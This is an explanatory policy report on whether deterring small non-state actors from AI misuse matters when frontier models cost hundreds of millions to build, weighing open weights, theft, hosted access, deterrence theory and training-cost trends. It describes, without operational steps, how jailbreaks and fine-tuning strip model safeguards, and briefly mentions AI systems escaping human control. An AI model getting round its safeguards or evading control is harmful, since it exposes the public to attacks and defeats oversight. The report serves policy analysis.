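# Whether deterring small, scattered actors matters if frontier AI takes state-scale resources

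## The question and the terms it uses

Few organisations can build the most capable artificial intelligence. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to shape. Governments worried about such systems therefore tend to look first at a few large firms and at one another. Terrorist groups, criminal gangs and scattered networks of developers are *diffuse actors*, meaning groups or people with no territory that a state could threaten in return. Hardly any of them could pay for a *frontier model*, a model at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given time.

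This report asks whether deterring small actors matters if only a few firms and states can build frontier AI models. Small actors can use models they can't build, because a company may publish a model, a thief may copy one, and anyone with a bank card can rent time on one. If building a model were the only way to use it, effort spent on deterring small actors would be mostly wasted. Small actors also don't need the best model. A model that can guide a novice through a dangerous task can still do so after better models appear, and the price of a given ability falls.

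In August 2025, the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) opened a project on how malicious non-state groups might get hold of AI. Its announcement, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), called the risks "relatively underexplored" and said policy debate had mostly reduced them to the diversion of autonomous weapons.

*Dangerous capability* here mainly means help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, also lists forged video, tailored phishing messages, target selection and cheap drones that navigate on their own as possible misuses. Those harms are real, but hacking and weapons are where a few people might do damage that once took a state. Nearly all of the twelve developers that had published safety policies by April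 2026 had also set thresholds for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University.

### How developers make a model

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are the *model weights*. The developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. After this training, the weights hold everything the model has learned and are stored in a computer file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

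*Pre-training* is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer feeds in billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and the network picks up general knowledge from them. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months and occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the finished model on selected data or tasks, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might continue the training on X-ray images. A developer might reward answers people approve of and penalise others, which is how a model learns to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability without a second giant run.

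A small actor may be interested in somebody else's model because pre-training, which gives a model its broad abilities, costs more than any small actor can afford, while adapting the model to a particular purpose afterwards is comparatively cheap. However, Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from letting a model do more computing each time someone uses it. The extra computing makes it more expensive for people to run a strong model on their own machines.

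The weights are also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. A filter that blocks dangerous questions is separate from the weights, so someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The model's tendency to refuse requests comes from fine-tuning and is stored in the weights, so removing it takes some further training.

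### Open-weight and hosted models

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models of early 2026, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a Truth on the Market commentary critical of current AI policy.

People often call open-weight models open source, which overstates what their developers have released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source traditionally means publishing code, data and methods, whereas many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. The distinction makes little difference for misuse, because a person who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights but not the training data or full code. Licences do not help much either. Meta's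 licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

A *hosted model* stays on computers that its provider controls. Users send requests through a website or programming interface and receive the output, but they never hold the model file. This lets the provider filter inputs and outputs, decide who gets access and enforce its rules of use, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains. The provider can also watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts or shut down the service.

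None of this works once the weights are published. Taking down the download page may slow their spread, but it doesn't affect the copies people already have. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open weights itself, so this is not a competitor's complaint about open models.

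Some cases fall in between. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Hosting a model does not guarantee safety either. Users find phrasings, called *jailbreaks*, that get past a provider's safeguards, and some providers sell fine-tuning, which customers can use to override a model's refusals.

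### Four routes to a dangerous capability

A small actor could train a model, adapt a released one, steal weights, or use a hosted model. These routes require very different resources.

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, a large team of specialists and tens of thousands of chips. Small, scattered actors therefore can't train one, though they can train weaker models, which cost far less.

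Adapting a small released model can take only one computer, free tools and some programming skill, while adapting the largest takes a million dollars or more and a professional team. For cheaper adaptations, developers use methods such as LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves most of the weights unchanged. Zhang estimates that a single high-end Nvidia chip costs roughly $40,000, a dedicated fine-tuning cluster costs between $50,000 and $1 million, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs more than that. Tse and colleagues conclude that the very largest open models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors, because even running one takes substantial hardware.

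They add that the work needs doing only once, which considerably weakens this reassurance. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and put the altered copy online, and ordinary users can then download it without any skill in fine-tuning. They still need a machine that can run it, or somebody willing to host it for them, so this reduces the expertise they need more than the hardware. Even so, more people could end up using the altered model than the number of groups able to adapt one would suggest.

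Stealing a model's weights takes far less money than training it, but the thief needs either the skill to break into a defended company or a person on the inside, and then enough computers to run the model. Zhang summarises a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that sorts would-be thieves into five classes. The first is amateurs, and the second is a single competent professional with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and his own equipment. The third is crime syndicates and insiders. The fourth is the world's leading hacking institutions in their routine operations, and the fifth is the same institutions in their highest-priority ones.

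Using a hosted model takes a subscription, a laptop and the ability to phrase a request. Consumer plans started at about $20 a month in April 2026, and Chan writes that a few hundred dollars buys access to frontier models. This is the only route by which someone with little money and no training can use them, and the only one where the provider can monitor use and refuse requests.

Most documented criminal activity so far has used hosted models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence and security institute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies can see misuse on their own services, but nobody can monitor a model running on a stranger's computer. Few such cases would be documented whether they were rare or common.

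### Who the small actors are

Developers are often vague about which malicious actors they are guarding against. In the policies that Zhang compared, Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" without further detail, while Magic, a smaller company, specifies a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published nothing of the kind, although they cannot take back a model once they release it.

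Zhang's solution is to rate an actor on six scales: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Four broad classes are enough for this question, and Zhang's scales help describe the actors in each.

A *lone individual* usually has very little money, but may have time or an unusual education. The person who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most about $75.

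A *small group* is a handful of people, perhaps a dozen, under informal leadership. Such groups also have little money. Zhang cites Oftedal's analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Criminal groups of the same size can be richer because their crimes bring in money, which terrorism generally does not.

A *well-funded criminal or terrorist organisation* has dozens or hundreds of members, a chain of command and the means to survive a failure. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Large ransomware gangs operate on millions of dollars. The most expensive case in Zhang's data is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack, whose chemical programme cost about $69 million. He warns that records at this level are sparse. Still, the sect spent more than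 enough to adapt any open model now available, though far less than a frontier model costs to build.

A *state-backed team* can draw on government money, laboratories and computing centres. Strictly, it is not a diffuse actor, because its sponsor has territory. The distinction is less clear in practice. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings essays, observes that models, talent and cloud computing cross borders, and that private companies and individual developers often stand somewhere between state regulation and non-state use.

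Ranking actors by money alone would mislead, as two of Zhang's worked examples show. One is a radicalised graduate microbiologist working alone with a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, and about a week. The microbiologist already has the knowledge and would mostly want help with planning, while the group can handle the software but lacks knowledge of its target. An AI model that is useless to one could therefore be valuable to the other.

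Roughly speaking, a lone individual can use hosted models and altered copies that other people have posted. A small group can also do some fine-tuning of its own. A rich organisation could adapt a large open model and might attempt a theft. Only a state-backed team can use all four routes.

### Deterrence and nonproliferation

The word "deter" covers measures that work differently. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, as when a passenger buys a train ticket because an inspector may fine him. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as when the station installs a gate that opens only for a ticket. *Nonproliferation* keeps a capability, or the things needed to make it, out of other people's hands whatever their intentions, as when parents put matches on a high shelf.

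Diffuse actors are the hardest to deter with punishment. They have no capital city to threaten, and they may be difficult to identify. Qi lists the difficulty of attribution, especially in hacking, among the things that make AI misuse dangerous. Open weights add to the difficulty because the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to a particular download. Punishment is still useful, since criminals do go to prison and most want to avoid it.

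Denial and nonproliferation do not depend on finding the actor. A provider practises denial when it filters requests to a hosted model, and a company practises nonproliferation when it guards its model's weights or decides not to publish them. Someone can therefore consistently believe that threats would not deter a terrorist cell and that securing the weights is still worthwhile.

Denial can also work far from any AI company. Michael O'Hanlon, writing alongside Chan and Qi, favours screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA and RNA to order. This screening works the same way whether the customer got instructions from a hosted model, a downloaded model that has been altered, or a textbook.

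## The strategic argument for guarding capability

The case for leaving small actors alone takes five steps.

1. Building a frontier model takes resources on the scale of a state or a very large firm.
2. Diffuse actors don't have such resources.
3. So diffuse actors can't build a frontier model.
4. So a government gains nothing by deterring them from building one.
5. So the government should spend its effort elsewhere, on the firms and rival states that can.

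The claim about cost in step 1 is true of general-purpose models, but not of all specialised ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they mention specialised models as an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. A specialised model of how viral proteins interact with human ones could help someone develop a weapon, and it might not need a frontier budget either.

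Step 2 is also fairly safe, since even a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo couldn't have paid for a frontier model. Steps 3 and 4 follow. Threatening a ten-person cell with prison for training a frontier model wouldn't deter anything, because the cell was never going to train one.

Step 5 doesn't follow without the premise, which the argument's supporters rarely state, that a diffuse actor is dangerous only if it can build a frontier model itself. This premise combines two claims. The first is that people can use only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues assume this to keep their mathematical model simple, then drop the assumption because people can also use hosted models, download published weights or steal unpublished ones. The second is that only frontier models are dangerous. That may be true in the month a capability first appears, but it becomes less true every year afterwards.

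Step 5 is still partly right. New capabilities usually appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, so a government that watches those firms gets early notice of what everyone else may have later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Some risks also depend on pushing the frontier forward, such as an AI system that escapes human control by outsmarting everyone. For those risks, it matters a good deal that small actors can't build frontier models. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), noting that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier company would. He thinks a world where each of them could run their own frontier lab would be scarier.

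### Changing what states want, limiting what small actors can do

In a strategy published in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat the frontier as a contest between great powers but still ask governments to act against small actors. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose one plan for rival states and another for what they call rogue actors.

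The plan for states tries to influence their intentions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

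Despite the name, this differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attacker by destroying its cities. A rival that wrecks a training run stops the project from succeeding, which is closer to denial. Either way, the rival must be able to find and reach the project. A frontier data centre is easy to find because it is a very large building full of chips that uses as much electricity as a town.

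A terrorist cell has no large data center to threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also regard rogue actors as less predictable than states, so a threat that would stop a government might not stop a terrorist. They therefore want to limit what rogue actors can do, whatever their intentions.

They propose three levers:

- **Compute security.** Governments track where advanced AI chips are and restrict their spread. The proposal includes features in the chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Someone without many chips can't train a large model or run one for thousands of users.
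- **Information security.** Developers lock down the weights of any model that people could misuse catastrophically, so that outsiders can't steal them and employees can't leak them.
- **AI safeguards.** Developers add technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack, such as training it to refuse.

Chip tracking and weight security address different routes to a dangerous capability, and each leaves a gap. Chip tracking makes training and large-scale use harder, but it hardly affects someone who needs only a single computer. Weight security stops theft and leaks, but not the release of weights that a developer publishes on purpose. It would work against small actors only if every developer with a dangerous model refrained from publishing it, including developers in countries that don't accept the policy.

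Safeguards work best on hosted models, but even there they are unreliable. In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published results from a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. When testers asked AI models to help malicious actors prepare for terrorist activity, almost a third of the responses were rated as giving meaningful uplift, despite the guardrails. These ratings don't show that people who read the responses would do any better at an attack. The article's more serious finding is that people can probably remove the guardrails from all open-weight models.

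### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied to the three men that same year in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with them that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that present defences couldn't reliably stop them. She also agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she doesn't think the only answer is to keep such models out of people's hands permanently.

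Her reason is that AI policy can have two kinds of target. A *frontier target* concerns the best current models. For example, a government that wants to know how fast the leading companies are approaching human-level AI can watch a few very expensive projects. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The cost of matching any given level of ability falls over time, even as the cost of building the best model rises. According to Toner, it often takes only a couple of years for the hardware required to go from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist who wants to make smallpox can use an older model if it is capable enough.

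The mathematical model that Pilz and colleagues had published two years earlier makes the point exact. Let *f*ₜ(*i*) be the performance that a developer can get in year *t* by spending *i* dollars on training. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys more performance each year:

*f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*)

This lets anyone with a given budget train a better model than before, which Pilz and colleagues call the *performance effect*. It also lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which they call the *access effect*. The performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead, while the access effect eventually gives small actors the capabilities those spenders used to have.

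Now suppose that a small group can spend *b* dollars and the richest developer can spend *M*, which is far more. The group can't build the frontier as long as

*f*ₜ(*b*) < *f*ₜ(*M*)

This can stay true for ever, because both sides go up. But suppose that helping a novice make a weapon takes a performance of *X*. The group can't train a model that does this as long as

*f*ₜ(*b*) < *X*

The capability a small group can reach keeps rising, while the level at which a model becomes dangerous stays fixed. Unless progress stalls first, the group will eventually be able to train a dangerous model, even if it is further behind the frontier than ever.

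As an invented example, suppose reaching *X* costs $100 million at first and the price halves every year. After seven years it costs less than $1 million, so a group with that much money can afford it. By then the leading developers might be spending billions on each model, and a government that looked only at the gap between them and the group would think it was getting safer.

In practice the group probably wouldn't have to wait seven years, only until somebody richer can afford to train the model and decides to publish the weights. The date it gets the model therefore depends mostly on the least cautious developer with enough money, and little on terrorists' budgets.

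Toner thinks this dooms any attempt to permanently prevent a dangerous ability from spreading. As the ability gets cheaper, a government has to watch more people and machines, as if a bomb needed less uranium every year. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. She doesn't reject the three levers entirely. Restricting chip exports can't stop somebody from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but it might limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that train a frontier model. She also doubts that firmware features would stop terrorists, but sees some promise in using them to check that the US and China are keeping an agreement. On her account, chip controls are much better suited to limiting who can build frontier AI than to keeping a fixed capability from spreading.

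### Is a fixed capability equally dangerous for ever?

Toner herself reports a reasonable objection to treating misuse as a fixed-capability problem, which is that defenders can use frontier models. If the best available model finds and fixes the holes in a company's software, a criminal with last year's model may find nothing left to exploit, even though that model is as capable as before. On this view, the gap between attackers and defenders matters most, so the frontier is the right target.

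How far this works depends on the field. It could work quite well in hacking, because people can patch software, though they don't always do so. A hospital or water company running ten-year-old software won't benefit from a frontier model that nobody has applied to it. Defence is much harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Nobody can patch the human immune system, and vaccines take time to make and distribute. A fixed level of biological ability therefore stays dangerous for longer than a fixed level of hacking ability, so the argument for keeping it away from small actors is stronger.

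Toner thinks defence with frontier models can work to some extent in some cases. She wants governments to treat the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which to prepare. She favours delays that lengthen it, such as the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years. Her position is quite close to that of some supporters of nonproliferation. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry about losing control of AI at least as much as about terrorists. On her reading, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang differ because they explicitly want to prevent the spread of misusable models indefinitely.

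The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI will progress. If progress were slow, a two-year delay would achieve little by itself, and an indefinite ban would have to become very intrusive. If progress were extremely fast, two years might be most of the time that mattered. Toner admits that very fast progress could leave too little time to adapt, and she is pessimistic about how the world would fare in that case.

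Alexander offers a different reason for leaving small actors alone for now. He expects governments to do little about a threat before it materialises and a great deal afterwards. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax campaign that kills two people instead of one would be enough to set off a panic and a ban. He also notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. He would rather save political effort for the danger of an AI takeover, where he doesn't expect any warning.

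Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one. But he thinks AI would probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. A bigger problem is that a ban can't recall the copies people already have. If the model used in the first small attack could also support a much larger one, a government that waited for that attack before acting would be too late to keep the model from anybody.

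### Weights without computers

Someone who has the weights of a powerful model still has to pay to run it, so part of the argument for ignoring small actors could still hold. *Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better with more *inference compute*, which is the computing used to answer requests rather than to train the model.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would happen if training levelled off while developers used a hundred times more computing to run each copy of a model. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, which by then would be most of the total cost. Stealing weights would become less attractive, and open weights would matter somewhat less for both useful and harmful purposes.

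The need for computing power most affects people who want to use a model on a large scale. A gang that wants thousands of copies of an AI agent attacking different companies at once needs a lot of chips, or the money to rent them. Controls on computing power could therefore limit the gang even after it has the model's weights.

Higher prices would not limit somebody who needs only a few answers. Instructions for a weapon and some help working out why an experiment failed take very little computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a good answer costs ten cents and the price rises a hundredfold to $10. The daily bill for a firm that answers a million questions a day would rise from $100,000 to $10 million. A plotter's bill for 200 questions would rise from $20 to $2,000, which most plotters could afford.

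Ord recognises this exception and thinks inference scaling could make such misuse more likely. If a model performs better when it has more time to work, someone can get a frontier-quality answer from a weaker model by paying for more computing. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. The gains often level off after inference compute has increased by a few factors of ten. Up to that point, a person with a handful of difficult questions has more models to choose from, including some that seemed too weak to be dangerous when their developers released them.

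The protection may not last even against large-scale use. Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, agrees that expensive inference is good news for now. Misusers with little money would have to go through a few large services, which are fairly good at blocking jailbreaks and have strong reasons not to help criminals. However, he expects costs will soon fall enough for people to run such models elsewhere. He worries that legislators will exempt open models from new laws while running them is expensive, and then fail to revise the laws when it becomes cheap. He also worries that governments will overreach, because surveillance is easy when every top-quality answer has to come from one of a few big computing clusters. Governments don't usually give up such powers once the reason for them has gone.

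### Where threats can still work

Punishment may still deter some of the people involved in an attack with a stolen or altered model. Such an attack may need several people, and some of them have more to lose than the attacker does.

The research on terrorism supports this distinction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, scholars applied deterrence theory, developed for states, to violent groups, the factions inside them and their individual supporters, according to a review by NSI (2024). Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, argued that governments could probably deter many groups, and parts of terrorists' support networks, from cooperating with the most dangerous organisations. For example, they thought governments could deter the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the Philippines, from working with al-Qaida and perhaps even coerce it into providing intelligence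 on al-Qaida's people. They also warned that using force against many groups at once gives those groups a common interest.

People who steal model weights are probably the easiest to deter. The company knows which employees had access to a model, so one who copies it is easier to trace, and has a salary to lose. Professional criminals steal for money, and prison would keep them from enjoying it. Hackers who work for a government are harder to deter because their own state protects them.

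Uploaders, who strip the safeguards from a model and post the altered copy, are harder to deter. Many of them have no wish to help terrorists and may just dislike refusals. The threat would therefore have to apply to the upload itself, which is impossible in countries where the upload is legal. It would also have to stop nearly everyone, because one upload is enough to make the altered model available. If 200 people could alter a model and a threat stopped 95% of them, ten would be left. The threat should work better for the largest models, because few teams can afford to adapt them, and a team with that much money usually has something that a court can seize.

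Paid helpers include people who rent out computers, fine-tune a model to order or sell laboratory equipment without asking questions. They mostly want money, so a real chance of prison can deter them. An article from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, gives a similar explanation for why terrorists' supporters are easier to deter than terrorists. Supporters generally help for one reason, to see the group's political demands met. The article recommends teaching them that terrorism rarely wins major concessions, which would discourage them without any threat. That could work on a sympathiser, but probably not on a server owner who doesn't care about the cause.

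The attackers themselves are the hardest to deter. The ICCT article describes terrorists' incentives as so complicated that even opposite government responses tend to benefit them. Trager and Zagorcheva respond to the common claim, especially in the popular press, that terrorists are irrational, but even a rational person can be impossible to threaten. Someone who expects to die in the attack doesn't fear the sentence, and every country already punishes mass murder about as severely as any crime. Someone who asks a downloaded model for instructions on a home computer may also leave no trace that the police could notice before the attack. If that person needs no helper and no stolen file, a government can still try to keep the dangerous model from reaching them, or make the next step harder, such as buying the materials.

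## What frontier training costs, and how fast a given capability gets cheaper

Estimates of what it costs to train a frontier model agree fairly well, but estimates of how fast the same capability then gets cheaper range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Whether a small group could wait for costs to fall and then train a dangerous model depends a good deal on the true rate.

### The price of one training run

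Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run whose size outsiders know. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six.

Many of these figures are informed guesses. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it labels the number speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible. Newer models may well have used more compute than Grok 4 without anyone outside the companies knowing.

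Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models in two ways. The first, which suits a company with its own data centre, adds the cost of electricity to a share of the chips' cost, based on how much of their working life the run uses up. The second multiplies chip-hours by the rental price. Renting comes out about twice as expensive on average, but costs have grown at nearly the same rate since 2016, by 2.4 times a year for owners and 2.6 times for renters. In June 2024 they expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

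That forecast still looks reasonable, though perhaps slightly early. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. The cost has therefore roughly doubled each year.

A small actor would have to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch, use a simple formula for the bill:

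cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume an Nvidia chip that can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak speed, a fraction called utilisation. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, repeating Grok 4's run would cost about $1.1 billion. A million dollars would buy 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than a thousandth of what the run needed.

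This is a rough calculation. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training done after pre-training, uses chips less efficiently, so the actual cost could be higher.

### The rest of the bill

Companies spend most of their research computing budget on work other than final training runs, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final runs of the models it released.

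Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their computing costs before selling shares in Hong Kong. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's.

The difference between the cost of a final training run and the cost of a research programme explains much of the argument over DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported that the final training of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same report that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending and concluded that frontier AI had become cheap. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies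 the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

The $5.6 million figure understates what V3 cost because it leaves out the work DeepSeek did to decide what to train, while the $1.6 billion figure overstates it because it covers machines that last for years and do many other jobs. Comparing only final training runs is fairer. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's run was therefore several times cheaper than a comparable American one, which is impressive but far short of a thousand times cheaper.

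If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at the other three companies, between about 10% and 23%, the whole effort would have cost $25 million to $60 million in computing. That is a guess about DeepSeek, but it gives some idea of what a skilled follower needs to spend. The top of that range is close to the $69 million that Aum Shinrikyo spent on its chemical programme.

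A follower might need to spend less, since it can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. If so, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their computing for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out its Hailuo video models, whose cost estimate is very uncertain. They call the evidence that catching up is cheaper inconclusive, which seems right with data from three companies.

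Staff costs come on top. Cottier and colleagues examined the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-4, and found that researchers' pay and equity made up 29% to 49% of the total. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, and electricity made up the small remainder.

Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures include the cost of running models for customers as well as building them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own use of its models.

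### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These four companies and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch.

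Private firms are spending this state-scale money, and they can borrow for it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. By late 2026 Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, almost all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

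But capital spending overstates what it takes to build one model. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A data centre also outlives any single training run and can earn money from customers between runs. A new developer can rent chips for a few months instead of spending the $38 billion that Epoch estimates a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs up front.

"State-scale" fairly describes a leading company's whole programme but exaggerates the cost of a single run. A rich company without data centres could probably afford a run costing hundreds of millions. MiniMax, which is several months or more behind the leaders, spent about twice as much on research computing in a year as Aum Shinrikyo spent on chemical weapons.

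Private funding also makes the big spenders easy to find. Much of what outsiders know about these costs comes from documents that companies filed to sell shares, and small groups don't file such documents.

### How the same ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown's access effect comes from cheaper chips and better training methods, and the two gains multiply.

Pilz and colleagues give two early examples. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. On these figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year for the image program and 3.2 a year for the language model.

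Better chips and lower computing needs roughly account for the fall in cost in the ImageNet case. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4 times a year. They also cite a study in which the computing needed for image classification halved every nine months, or fell 2.5 times a year. Multiplying 1.4 by 2.5 gives 3.5, close to the observed yearly fall in cost of 3.8 times.

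The leaders benefit from the same gains, so the performance effect keeps them ahead. In language models they have also raised their budgets every year, so their models have improved faster than efficiency gains alone would allow.

The lead can shrink where extra performance stops being useful. Computers could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and spending a billion dollars on the problem today would gain a company almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leaders reach it, greater efficiency mainly helps everyone behind them catch up. If advice on some dangerous task has such a ceiling, a small actor would eventually get advice as good as anyone's.

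Another way to track how access widens is to count large training runs. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting only well-known models and assuming that current trends continue. The threshold measures training compute rather than capability, and a 10²⁶ FLOP model trained in 2030 should be much better than Grok 3.

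Epoch finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level. Even at the slower rate, Leicht's worry that expensive inference would protect only temporarily looks justified.

### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

Three estimates of how much language models gain each year from better methods differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, estimated that catching up with an existing capability got 16 to 60 times cheaper a year.

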